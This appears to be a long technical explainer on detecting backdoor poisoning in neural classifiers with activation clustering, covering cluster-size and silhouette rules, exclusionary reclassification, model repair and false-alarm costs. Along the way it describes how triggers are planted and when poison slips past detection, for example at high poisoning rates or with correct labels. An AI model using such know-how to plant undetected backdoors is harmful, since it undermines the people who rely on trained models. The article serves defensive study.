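In Chen and colleagues' experiments, k-means separated poisoned and clean examples into different clusters more than 99% of the time. If 15% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should therefore hold about 15% of the examples and the other about 85%. Chen and colleagues also found that a clean class tended to split into two clusters of roughly equal size.

Under the relative size rule, the defender estimates the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and flags any cluster that holds less than that share.

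The defender's estimate of the poisoned share must refer to a single class, because an attacker can put all the poison in one. On CIFAR-10, someone who controls 2% of the training set can supply 17% of the target class, so a defender who set the limit at 2% would miss the attack. The limit must also be somewhat higher than the estimate. If the defender correctly guesses that 15% of a class is poisoned and flags only clusters below 15%, a cluster that holds exactly 15% is not flagged.

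A defender who knows little about the attacker may prefer a high size limit, but a high limit also flags clean classes that split unevenly. trojanvision uses a limit of 35% unless the user changes it. On CIFAR-10, mislabelled poison stays below 35% of the target class only while the dataset poisoning rate is below about 5.4%. At higher rates, the poisoned cluster is too large for the rule to flag, even if k-means separates it perfectly. Above about 18.6%, the clean examples make up less than 35% of the class, and the rule flags them instead.

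### The "smaller" and "distance" rules

The simplest rule flags whichever cluster has fewer examples. It is called "smaller" in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and "size" in trojanvision. The rule needs no threshold, but it flags a cluster in every class, including clean ones. In the ten clean classes for which Chen and colleagues report cluster sizes, the smaller cluster held between 30% and 47% of the examples, or 40% on average, so a defender who deleted the flagged clusters would lose that share of the clean data.

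The "smaller" rule makes sense when the defender knows that every class contains poison, as in Chen and colleagues' main digit experiment. It can also select suspects for a slower test, such as retraining.

The "distance" rule ignores size and looks at where a cluster lies. It does not appear in the 2018 paper. The toolbox's documentation says only that the rule uses the distance between the clusters, and trojanvision describes it as flagging clusters far from the centre of their own class. *Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* (2022), a patent, gives a more detailed version:

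1. Compute the median activations of each cluster and of each label.
2. Measure the distance from the cluster's median to the median of its own label.
3. Measure the distance from the cluster's median to the median of every other label.
4. Classify the cluster as poisoned if another label is at least as close as its own.

In the three-neuron network, speed-limit signs have the activations (10, 0, 0), stop signs (0, 10, 0) and stop signs with a yellow square (0, 10, 10). If 15% of the examples labelled "speed limit" are stop signs with a square, the median activations for that label are (10, 0, 0). The poisoned cluster is 17.3 from the speed-limit median and 10 from the stop-sign median, so the rule flags it. The clean cluster is 0 from the speed-limit median and 14.1 from the stop-sign median, so it passes.

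This rule needs no estimate of the amount of poison, and it points to the likely source class. But it assumes that most examples with the label are clean, so that they determine the label's median, and that the poisoned examples lie closer to their source class than to the target class. In Granziol's plot of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, triggered images instead gathered near the target class.

Algorithm 1 reduces activations to ten numbers separately for each class, so the first number for a stop sign and the first for a speed-limit sign measure different things. Distances between classes are meaningful only if the defender uses the full activations or reduces all the classes together.

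### What the silhouette score measures

Poison should produce two distinct groups, while a clean class should look like one group that k-means has cut in two. The silhouette score measures how distinct the two clusters are. For each example, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from the example to the other examples in its own cluster, and b is the average distance from the example to the examples in the other cluster. With more than two clusters, b refers to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 if the example is much nearer to its own cluster, about 0 if it lies on the border, and negative if it is nearer to the other cluster. The silhouette score of a whole class is usually the average over all its examples.

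A silhouette score above 0 does not mean there is a gap between the clusters. If a class has four examples at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and k-means splits them in the middle, the score is about 0.47 even though the examples are evenly spaced.

| Example | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 5 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.60 |

The average silhouette score is 0.47 even though the examples are evenly spaced, because any cut through the middle of a group leaves most examples nearer to their own half than to the other.

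The silhouette score is useful only in comparison with the score a clean class would give. If a class has clean examples at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and poisoned ones at 9 and 10, clustering the two groups separately gives an average score of 0.82. Without the poisoned examples, k-means splits the clean ones into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and the average is 0.47.

Chen and colleagues recommend using a trusted dataset to estimate the silhouette score expected for clean data. Without one, they suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. If a class scores above the cut-off, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, assuming that the attacker cannot have poisoned more than half of the class.

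### Why are the scores so low?

The cut-off of 0.10 is much lower than the 0.47 scored by the four evenly spaced points because the activations are clustered in more dimensions. In the four-point example, all the distance between points lies along the line that k-means cuts. With ten components, k-means typically separates the clusters along one direction, and the other nine add about the same amount to a and to b. This makes the two averages nearly equal, so s falls towards 0.

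By a rough calculation, a clean class that k-means cuts in half has a silhouette score of about 0.06 with ten components. Suppose the d components are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, as they would be after whitening. The average squared distance is then 2d − 1.27 between two examples in the same half and 2d + 1.27 between examples in different halves. For d = 10, these are 18.7 and 21.3. Their square roots are 4.33 and 4.61, so the silhouette score is about (4.61 − 4.33) / 4.61 = 0.06.

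Suppose one component has one value for every clean example in a poisoned class and another value for every poisoned example. The component still has a variance of 1, so if a share p of the class is poisoned, the squared gap between the two values is 1 / (p(1 − p)), or 7.8 for 15% poison. The average squared distance is then 18 within the clean or poisoned group and 25.8 between them, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.17.

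| Components kept | Clean class | 15% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A silhouette cut-off of 0.10 suits ten components but can fail with other numbers. With six, a clean class reaches 0.10. With fourteen, a class with 30% poison falls below it even though the separation is perfect. Chen and colleagues tried all three numbers but report only one set of silhouette scores, so they don't show whether their cut-off works for each.

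The scores in the table are also lower for 30% poison than for 15%. Whitening fixes the variance along the direction that separates the clusters, so the gap between them shrinks as the minority cluster grows. An attack that poisons more of the data can therefore be harder to recognise by its silhouette score.

### How averaging hides the smaller cluster

A class's silhouette score also depends on how the defender averages the scores of its examples. *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas) compares two methods. The usual one, and the only one in scikit-learn, averages over all examples. The other averages within each cluster and then takes the mean of those averages, so each cluster counts equally.

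One experiment used a dataset of four clusters with 100 points each, two of which overlapped. The average silhouette score was 0.623, whether taken over all points or by cluster. Adding 5,000 points to a cluster that lay apart from the others raised the average over all points by 41%, although the overlapping clusters were still just as hard to tell apart. The average by cluster hardly changed. When the points were instead added to a cluster close to its neighbours, the average over all points fell.

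A poisoned class is usually unbalanced in the same way. Suppose 10% of a class is poisoned, and the average silhouette score is 0.50 for the poisoned examples and 0.12 for the clean ones. The average over all examples is 0.16, barely above Chen and colleagues' upper cut-off. The average by cluster, which gives both clusters equal weight, is 0.31. A defender could use the average by cluster, but would need new cut-offs for it.

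An exact silhouette score requires the distance between every pair of examples, which is about 18 million distances for a class of 6,000, so defenders may compute it on a random sample. If 1% of the class is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing no poison. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend drawing the same number of points from each cluster when averaging the score by cluster.

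### Which rules do the libraries offer?

| Rule | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | trojanvision | BackdoorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative size | Not listed | Yes, 35% by default | Yes |
| Distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silhouette score | Not listed | Yes, 0.10 by default | Yes |

By default, trojanvision flags a class only when both of its rules indicate poisoning. It first checks whether the class's silhouette score is high enough, with a cut-off of 0.10, and only then applies the relative size rule, with its limit of 35%. Chen and colleagues' silhouette test instead treats the smaller cluster as poisoned whatever its size.

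### How do the rules do on the 2018 results?

Chen and colleagues applied their tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Seven were digit classes (0 to 5, and "7+", which merges the 7s, 8s and 9s), two were LISA traffic-sign classes (speed limits and warnings), and one came from the film reviews. In the poisoned versions, poison made up 15% of each digit class and the speed-limit class, and 30% of the warning-sign class.

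| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Merged 7+ | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
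| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The cluster sizes in the poisoned classes match the amount of poison almost exactly. The clean classes are less consistent. In six of them the smaller cluster held at least 42% of the examples, but the digit 5 and the speed-limit signs split 37/63, and the digit 4 and the merged class split 30/70. In the merged class, k-means may have partly separated one digit from the other two.

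Applying the rules to these figures gives the following errors:

| Rule | Poisoned classes missed | Clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of 0.15 or more | 3: digit 2, speed-limit signs, warning signs | 0 |
| Silhouette of 0.10 or more | 1: warning signs | 3: digit 1, merged 7+, speed-limit signs |
| Smaller cluster under 35% | 0 | 2: digit 4, merged 7+ |
| Silhouette of 0.10 or more, and smaller cluster under 35% | 1: warning signs | 1: merged 7+ |
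| Always flag the smaller cluster | 0 | 10 |

Two poisoned classes have published silhouette scores equal to a cut-off, 0.10 for the digit 2 and 0.15 for the merged class. These scores are rounded to two decimals, so either silhouette rule could miss one more poisoned class if applied to the unrounded values.

No silhouette cut-off gets all twenty cases right, because two poisoned classes score 0.10 or less and three clean ones score 0.11. The best cut-off, 0.12, would miss two poisoned classes and flag no clean ones. Cluster size works slightly better, since a limit between 29% and 30% would classify all twenty correctly. But a defender could choose that limit only with hindsight, and the margin is one percentage point.

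Adding the silhouette check to the 35% limit clears the clean digit 4 but also clears the poisoned warning signs. Most defenders would be worse off, because a false alarm on the merged class removes 30% of its clean examples, while missing the poison leaves two working backdoors in the model. K-means had perfectly separated the poisoned warning signs from the clean ones, so the error comes entirely from the test that followed.

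These results probably also overstate how well the rules work. Chen and colleagues chose the range of 0.10 to 0.15 after seeing scores from these same datasets, and almost all the poisoned classes contained about the same amount of poison. Clean classes in other datasets may split less evenly.

### Does a poisoned class always score higher than a clean one?

Chen and colleagues claim that every class had a higher silhouette score with poisoned examples in it than without them. If so, a defender with trusted data could set a separate cut-off for each class and avoid the errors caused by using the same cut-off for all of them.

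The published figures support this for nine of the ten classes. The warning signs score 0.09 in both versions, so a cut-off based on clean warning signs would not detect the poison. For the digit 2 and the speed-limit signs, the poisoned version scores only 0.02 higher. The paper gives one score per case, without repeated training runs, so it is impossible to tell whether a difference of 0.02 exceeds the variation between runs.

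The large amount of poison among the warning signs may explain the tie. With ten whitened components and perfect separation, the rough calculation gives 0.11 for a class with 30% poison, close to the measured 0.09. For the negative reviews, 9% of which were poisoned, it gives 0.23, and the measured score was 0.30, the second highest in the table. The eight classes with 15% poison average 0.19, compared with a calculated 0.17, but they range from 0.10 to 0.33, so other properties of the data clearly matter too.

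Setting the cut-off from trusted data would also give up one of the method's main advantages, that it needs no trusted data. Chen and colleagues tried the gap statistic as another measure of whether one cluster or two fitted a class better, but reported that it was "largely unsuccessful".

### Looking inside a suspect cluster

A person can settle some doubtful cases by looking at what the clusters contain. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the pictures in a cluster and arranging them in a mosaic, or averaging them into a single picture. In the class labelled 0, one cluster averaged to a 0 and the other to a 9. In the speed-limit class, a mosaic of the poisoned cluster showed stop signs with a sticker.

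For text, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They first excluded words common across the whole dataset so that differences between clusters would stand out. The larger cluster contained 4,798 negative reviews, with words such as "bad", "dull" and "never". The smaller one contained 479, and its leading words included "good", "fun" and the made-up signature that served as the trigger.

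This check is quick because the defender looks at two summaries per class instead of thousands of examples. The defender would probably judge the merged digit class clean, since both summaries would show only 7s, 8s and 9s. The check relies on poison looking out of place in its class, so it can catch mislabelled poison but not poison with a correct label.

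## How does retraining without a suspect cluster test it?

Cluster sizes and silhouette scores describe the shape of a class's activations, but not whether the examples in a cluster match their label. Chen and colleagues proposed a slower test, exclusionary reclassification, which checks this directly:

1. Remove the suspect cluster from the training set.
2. Train a new network on the remaining examples.
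3. Classify the removed examples with the new network.
4. Count l, the removed examples that the new network classifies as their label.
5. Count p, the removed examples that it assigns to the most common other class.
6. Divide l by p to get the ExRe score, and compare it with a threshold T.

Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold of T = 1, so a cluster that scores above 1 counts as clean and one that scores below 1 counts as poisoned. For a poisoned cluster, the most common other class is the likely source class.

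The new network is trained without the suspect cluster, so it classifies those examples using only what it learned from the rest of the data. The original network wouldn't work for this test because it learned to give the poisoned examples their wrong label.

The three-neuron network illustrates how mislabelled poison should be classified after retraining without it. The network gave the yellow square weight towards "speed limit" only because the training set contained stop signs with squares that were mislabelled as speed limits. If a network trained without those signs gives the square no weight, a stop sign with a square, at (0, 10, 10), scores 0 for speed limit and 10 for stop, so the network classifies it as a stop sign.

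The retrained network usually gives the removed clean examples their original label because the rest of their class stays in the training set. If the defender removes some ordinary speed-limit signs, the network can still learn what a speed-limit sign looks like from the others. Clean-label poison passes the test for the same reason. A cluster that mixes poisoned and clean examples gets a single score, which will be wrong for some of them.

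### Two clusters of 600 examples

Suppose a defender removes a cluster of 600 examples from each of two classes and retrains.

| | Classified as label (l) | Most common other class (p) | Other classes | ExRe score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 12 | 540 | 48 | 0.02 | Poisoned |
| Second cluster | 560 | 20 | 20 | 28 | Clean |

With T = 1, the test only checks which of the two counts is larger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Using Exclusionary Reclassification* (Angel, Chen and Ludwig, 2021), an IBM patent application, describes it that way, with an adjustable threshold as an option. Comparing counts avoids dividing by zero when every removed example keeps its label. It also treats the cluster as clean when the counts are equal, a case the 2018 paper leaves open.

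The ExRe score is less reliable when the poison comes from many source classes, because p counts only one of them. Suppose the new network assigns 60 of the 600 removed examples to their labeled class and splits the other 540 evenly among nine other classes. Each of those nine gets 60, so the score is 1, even though 90% of the cluster did not keep its label. A defender can guard against this by also checking the share of removed examples that keep their label, which is only 10% here.

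### Which cluster to remove

Angel and colleagues remove and test the smaller of the two clusters in each class, one class at a time. Removing the larger one could make a clean cluster look poisoned. If 15% of the "speed limit" class is poisoned and the defender removes the clean 85%, the only examples left with that label are stop signs with yellow squares. The new network would probably learn that a square means "speed limit" and assign many real speed-limit signs to other classes.

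The retraining test relies on the same assumption as the silhouette rule, that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class. If most of the class is poisoned, the smaller cluster is the clean one, and the test may flag it.

### How did the test do in 2018?

Chen and colleagues ran exclusionary reclassification on the same ten classes as their other tests, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The table gives their published figures.

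| Class | Poisoned: classified as source | Poisoned: classified as label | Poisoned: ExRe score | Clean: classified as label | Clean: ExRe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 90% | 1% | 0.01 | 96% | 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 98% | 0% | 0 | 91% | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 98% | 1% | 0.01 | 97% | 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 94% | 1% | 0.01 | 89% | 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 92% | 0% | 0 | 86% | 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 97% | 0% | 0 | 57% | 9.4 |
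| Merged 7+ | 90% | 5% | 0.01 | 62% | 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 45% | 0% | 0.13 | 75% | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 99% | 1% | 0 | 100% | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 95% | 5% | 0.01 | 100% | 315.5 |

A threshold of 1 classifies all twenty cases correctly, since poisoned clusters score at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best of their automatic tests, and their figures support this. No silhouette cut-off separated the same twenty cases, and the size rule did so only with a limit chosen in hindsight. The threshold of 1 needs no tuning, because a score of 1 means that as many examples keep their label as move to one other class.

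Two results are less clear-cut than the scores suggest. The new network classified only 57% of the removed clean 5s as 5s. When k-means splits a clean class by writing style, the new network may be trained without one of the styles and then misclassify those digits. Of the poisoned signs labelled "speed limit", the network classified only 45% as "stop", although it classified none as "speed limit". This is an exception to Chen and colleagues' statement that the new network classifies most removed poison as its source class.

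### Do the scores match the percentages?

Several of the published scores are inconsistent with the percentages printed above them. The clearest case is the poisoned speed-limit signs. If 0% of the examples kept their label and 45% were classified as the source class, the ExRe score should be about 0, and no more than 0.01 after allowing for rounding, but the table has 0.13. Chen and colleagues' workshop proceedings version of the paper has the same figures.

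Two other scores printed for poisoned clusters are too low. In the negative reviews, 5% of the removed examples kept their label and 95% went to the only other class, so the score should be 0.05, not the printed 0.01. In the merged 7+ class, 5% kept their label and 90% went to one other class, so the score should be 0.06, but it is also printed as 0.01.

The merged class and the speed-limit signs are adjacent in the table, so their scores may have been swapped. The poison in the merged class came from 4s, 5s and 6s. If the 90% covers all three digits, the most common of them received at least 30%, and the score should lie between 0.06 and 0.17. A score of 0.13 would fit that range, and 0.01 would fit the speed-limit signs. The swap is a guess, and it doesn't explain the result for the negative reviews.

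Six of the ten clean scores are also impossible. Among the clean 0s, 96% kept their label, so at most about 4% went to any other class. The score should be at least 21 even allowing for rounding, but the table has 15.18. The scores for the digits 1, 2 and 3 and the warning signs are too low for the same reason. The merged class's score of 23.74 is too high. Because 38% of its examples were spread over seven other classes, at least one of those classes must have received 5.4% or more, so the score can't exceed about 12.

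Chen and colleagues don't explain the differences, but the scores and the percentages might come from different training runs or different clusters. The differences don't change any of the results, because scores calculated from the percentages still put every poisoned cluster below 1 and every clean one above it. But the margin is narrower than it looks, since the clean 5s would score only 57 / 43, or 1.3, if all those that lost their label were classified as the same digit.

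### What the test costs

Each test requires training another network. If the defender tests one cluster from each class separately, a dataset with 10 classes takes 10 extra training runs and one with 1,000 classes takes 1,000. Each run is more expensive for larger models. For a model that takes weeks to train, even one extra run doubles the training cost.

A defender can retrain fewer times by first applying a rule that needs no retraining. On the 2018 results, a size limit of 35% flags all ten poisoned classes and only two clean ones. Retraining for those twelve clusters would clear the two false alarms and leave no errors, with eight fewer runs than testing every class. However, retraining can't catch poison that the size limit missed.

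Chen and colleagues' definition also lets the defender remove several clusters at once, so one run could test every class. This works well if most classes are clean and the removed clusters are small. But if clean classes split as evenly as they did in the 2018 experiments, the defender would remove about 40% of the examples, and the retrained network would be less accurate and more likely to misclassify clean examples.

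Continuing to train the old network without the suspect cluster would take less computation than training a new one, and the patent application mentions updating the first network as an option. This is risky because the old network has already learned the backdoor, and clean examples without the trigger do little to remove it. The network might still assign the removed poisoned examples their given labels, so they would pass as clean.

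### When the toolbox added the test

IBM Research added activation clustering to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in version 0.3.0, but exclusionary reclassification, the test that Chen and colleagues considered best, came much later. The *ART 1.11.0* release notes list it as a new feature. Researchers using earlier versions had to write the test themselves or judge clusters by rules that take less computation, such as size. The rules in trojanvision don't retrain the network either. A poor published result for activation clustering may therefore reflect a weaker test than exclusionary reclassification.

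In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the defender flags suspicious clusters with a faster rule, such as "smaller" or "distance", then rechecks only those clusters with exclusionary reclassification. If a cluster still looks poisoned, the software adds the suspected source class to its report and relabels the cluster's examples. The threshold for this check has no default value, so users must set it to 1 to match the paper.

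### What a person can add

Exclusionary reclassification finds examples that don't look like their label, but it can't distinguish poisoning from accidental mislabelling. Suppose annotators have mistakenly labelled several hundred handwritten 7s as 1s, and k-means has put them in one cluster. A network retrained without that cluster would classify them as 7s, and the ExRe score would be close to 0, just as for poison. Removing them is still sensible, but the defender may want to know whether someone attacked the dataset.

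A mosaic of the cluster's images shows whether they share a mark, such as a yellow square. An average of the images is quicker to read and usually shows the source class, but it blurs a trigger whose position varies between images. The toolbox can produce a mosaic for every cluster, but 1,000 classes would give 2,000 mosaics, so a person would probably look only at the clusters that the automatic tests flagged.

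In the film reviews, the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". It was the first word in both topics that Chen and colleagues extracted from the poisoned cluster, and it appeared in neither topic from the clean cluster. A defender who noticed this strange word could then read a few of the reviews. One was "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse", which is plainly not negative.

Inspecting the removed examples also helps when the ExRe score is near the threshold. If a defender saw only 5s in the removed half of a clean class labeled 5, they could keep those images even if the new network had misclassified many of them.

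### Repairing the model

Once the defender has found the poison, the network still contains the backdoor. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to remove it:

- Delete the poisoned examples and train a new network from scratch.
- Relabel the poisoned examples with their source class and continue training the existing network on them.

If only one cluster is poisoned, the defender can remove it without retraining again. The network trained to test that cluster has already learned from everything except the poison, so it can replace the backdoored one.

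Relabelling is faster when the defender has identified the poison without retraining, for example by inspecting it. It also teaches the network that the trigger doesn't matter, since a stop sign with a square now carries the label "stop". Chen and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier trained on data that was 33% poisoned. The repair reduced the network's test error for each digit from between 31% and 35% to between 0% and 1.6%.

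The test set included both clean and triggered pictures. Before the repair, the error averaged 33.3% over the ten digits, as expected if a third of the pictures had the trigger and the network misclassified almost all of those and no others. After the repair, the error averaged 0.7%. If a third of the pictures did have the trigger, then even if all the remaining errors were on triggered pictures, the network misclassified only about 2% of them.

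The repair took 14 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. Each repair epoch was also shorter, because it covered only the relabelled examples instead of the whole dataset. If those examples were a third of the data, training from scratch processed about 17 times as many pictures as the repair.

This experiment favoured relabelling because every digit was a source class, so the relabelled examples covered all ten digits. In the traffic-sign attack, they would all be stop signs. A network that continues training only on stop signs could start to classify other signs as stop signs, so the defender would be wise to mix in examples from the other classes. If a cluster's poison comes from more than one class, as with the poisoned warning signs, which included both stop signs and speed-limit signs, giving all the examples one label leaves some of them mislabelled.

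False alarms also do more harm with relabelling than with deletion. A defender who mistakenly deletes a clean cluster of 5s loses some examples of that class, but relabelling the cluster as 3s would add hundreds of wrong labels to the training set.

According to the *ART 0.7.0* release notes, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox added a repair method based on retraining well before it added exclusionary reclassification. The current version continues training on the relabelled examples for up to 50 epochs. By default, it trains on 70% of them, tests on the other 30%, and accepts a backdoor success rate of up to 1%. The test examples can be used to measure that rate because they contain the trigger.

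## What happens when a class contains no poison?

An attacker who targets one class out of ten leaves the other nine clean, and many datasets are never attacked. K-means still splits every clean class in two. A clean class passes the size rule if the two clusters are similar in size, and it passes the silhouette test if they lie close together. Some clean classes fail one or both.

### Why a compact group splits in half

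Splitting a class lowers W, the total squared distance to the cluster means. The reduction per example is s(1 − s)g², where s is the share of examples in the smaller cluster and g is the distance between the two means. Cutting off a small piece at the edge makes g large but s(1 − s) small, while cutting through the middle raises s(1 − s) to its maximum of 0.25 but makes g smaller.

The table shows how these effects balance for a bell curve with a variance of 1.

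| Share in the smaller cluster | Distance between means | Reduction in W per example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| 15% | 1.83 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.22 |

A 50/50 split is best, but 40/60 is almost as good. A slight skew in the activations can therefore move the best split well away from the middle. This may be why the clean classes in Chen et al. split anywhere from 47/53 to 30/70.

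The direction of the split is harder to predict than the sizes of the two halves. After whitening, all ten components have the same variance, so if the class is one round cloud, every direction gives an equally good split and the result depends on the starting centres. Two runs could produce halves of similar size that contain different examples.

### Classes with natural subgroups

A clean class can also contain a subgroup that differs sharply from the rest. Suppose 10% of the warning signs are traffic-light warnings, which all have one value along some whitened direction, while the other signs all have another. Separating them lowers W by 1 per example, more than the 0.64 from cutting a bell-shaped direction in half. K-means would therefore produce a 10/90 split, the same split it would produce if 10% of the class were poisoned.

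After whitening, a subgroup's size doesn't affect how easily it can be separated, so small clean groups are as easy to separate as poisoned ones. Without whitening, a subgroup has to be further from the rest of the class to determine the split. By a rough calculation, a 10% subgroup must lie about 2.7 standard deviations away, measured along the direction in which the class varies most, and a 30% subgroup about 1.7.

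Near-duplicate images can form a subgroup within a clean class because their activations are almost identical. The LISA traffic sign images come from video taken from a moving car, so the same sign may appear in several frames. A few heavily repeated signs could form a tight group.

A class with many subgroups can still split evenly if several of them fall on each side. The 2018 warning-sign class included many kinds of sign and split 45/55. A class with three equal subgroups is more likely to cause a false alarm. If k-means keeps each subgroup whole, the split is 33/67, which puts the smaller cluster just under a 35% size limit.

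*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* makes the same objection to activation clustering. Its density-based method, CCA-UD, often finds several clusters in a clean class, so it does not treat a small cluster as evidence of poison. It tests a cluster by subtracting the average activations of trusted examples of the class from the cluster's average, adding the difference to the activations of trusted examples from other classes, and checking whether the network now assigns those examples to the class under test. The difference should cause this misclassification if it comes from a trigger, but rarely if it comes from ordinary variation within the class.

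### False alarms on clean data

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Tamang tested activation clustering on unpoisoned data from CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. Tamang trained a small image classifier for ten passes through each dataset and repeated this with five random seeds, numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights.

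The detector differed from the 2018 method in a few ways:

- It used activations from the network's third block, before the network averages each feature over the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, this gave 8,192 numbers per picture.
- It reduced these numbers to ten with PCA instead of ICA.
- It flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of the class.

On PneumoniaMNIST, the detector flagged no images in any of the five runs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged none in three runs, but it flagged 1,731 (3.5%) and 1,499 (3.0%) of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang has no explanation for this, though the preprint suggests, without testing the idea, that some networks may separate near-duplicates or visual subgroups within a class.

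Under a 35% limit, the detector can flag at most 1,750 of the 5,000 pictures in a CIFAR-10 class. The two totals equal 34.6% and 30.0% of one class, so the simplest explanation is that each run raised a false alarm on a single class. A class that splits at around 35/65 could easily be flagged in one run and not in the next. Tamang does not report which classes the flagged pictures came from, so this is a guess.

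The detector may have raised two false alarms in 50 splits of clean classes (ten classes in each of five runs), a rate of 4%. PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes, so it gave ten splits, none of which raised a false alarm. At a 4% rate, ten splits would produce no false alarms 66% of the time, so this result does not show that X-rays are less prone to false alarms than photographs.

Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an example only if it is in the suspect cluster and ranks in the top 10% of its class on the spectral score of Tran and colleagues. This rule still flagged some clean pictures in the same two runs, but it can flag at most about 500 pictures in a class of 5,000.

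### How high do clean classes score?

The silhouette test depends on clean classes scoring lower than poisoned ones. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found that this can fail. They studied natural backdoors, triggers that work on a network even though nobody poisoned its training data. In one case, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a normally trained network assign about 94% of test pictures to one class.

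Tao and colleagues applied activation clustering to the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, using networks already trained on ImageNet. They compared the silhouette scores of clean sets with those of sets that also contained pictures with a natural trigger. In their plots, the scores of the two groups overlap, and many clean sets score higher than sets that contain triggered pictures.

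This is weak evidence about poisoned training data, because the networks had never trained on triggered pictures and so had not learned a separate feature for the trigger. Tao and colleagues attribute the overlap to natural backdoors using the same features as ordinary classification. The validation set also has only about 50 pictures per class, which makes the scores noisy. Still, the wide spread among the clean sets makes it hard to use one cut-off for every class.

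Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, published silhouette scores for every class of three poisoned networks. Their trigger was a change to selected frequencies in the picture, too faint for a person to notice. They relabelled the altered pictures as the first class, so the other nine classes were clean. The silhouette tables don't identify the dataset, but it is presumably CIFAR-10, the only one of the paper's four datasets with ten classes.

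| Network | Dataset poisoning rate | Score of the poisoned class | Scores of the nine clean classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.0% | 0.322 | 0.318 to 0.363 |
| ResNet34 | 0.4% | 0.321 | 0.311 to 0.357 |
| ResNet50 | 0.4% | 0.307 | 0.309 to 0.343 |

Every class scores at least twice 0.15, the highest cut-off in the range Chen and colleagues gave. A defender who used that cut-off would flag all ten classes in all three networks, including all 27 clean splits. The poisoned class doesn't stand out, and in ResNet50 it has the lowest score of the ten.

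The scores are high mainly because Hammoud and Ghanem kept two principal components instead of ten. The rough calculation that gave 0.06 for a clean class with ten whitened components gives 0.28 with two. Without whitening, the second component also has less variance than the first, which raises the calculated score further, to 0.31 if it has four-fifths of the first's variance and 0.36 if it has half. The published scores fall almost exactly in that range, so they are about what a clean class without subgroups would produce.

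A silhouette cut-off of 0.10 to 0.15 is meaningless with two components. Every class would score above the 0.10 cut-off in trojanvision's combined rule, so only the size limit would have any effect.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 1,000 examples, and 150 examples in one class are poisoned, leaving 9,850 clean examples. Assume that k-means separates the poison perfectly, that each rule flags the poisoned cluster, and that the nine clean classes behave like the average of the ten clean classes from 2018. A defender who deletes every flagged cluster would lose the following amounts of clean data.

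| Rule | Clean examples deleted | Share of all clean data | Poison as a share of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag the smaller cluster | 3,591 | 36% | 4% |
| Silhouette of 0.10 or more | 981 | 10% | 13% |
| Smaller cluster under 35% | 540 | 5% | 22% |
| Silhouette of 0.10 or more, and smaller cluster under 35% | 270 | 3% | 36% |

Even the most selective rule in the table deletes more clean examples than poisoned ones. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten clean classes, and two classes cause all of the size limit's errors.

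Deleting a cluster also does more harm than its size suggests, because a cluster is not a random sample. For example, the retrained network misclassified many of the clean 5s. Deleting the same number of 5s at random would probably have done much less damage, since the remaining 5s would still have covered every style of handwriting.

The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of clean classes. If each clean class has a probability f of being flagged, and the classes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n clean classes is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table sets f to 4%, the rate suggested by Tamang's CIFAR-10 runs; 20%, the rate for the 35% size limit on the 2018 classes; and a more optimistic 1%.

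| Clean classes | f = 1% | f = 4% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

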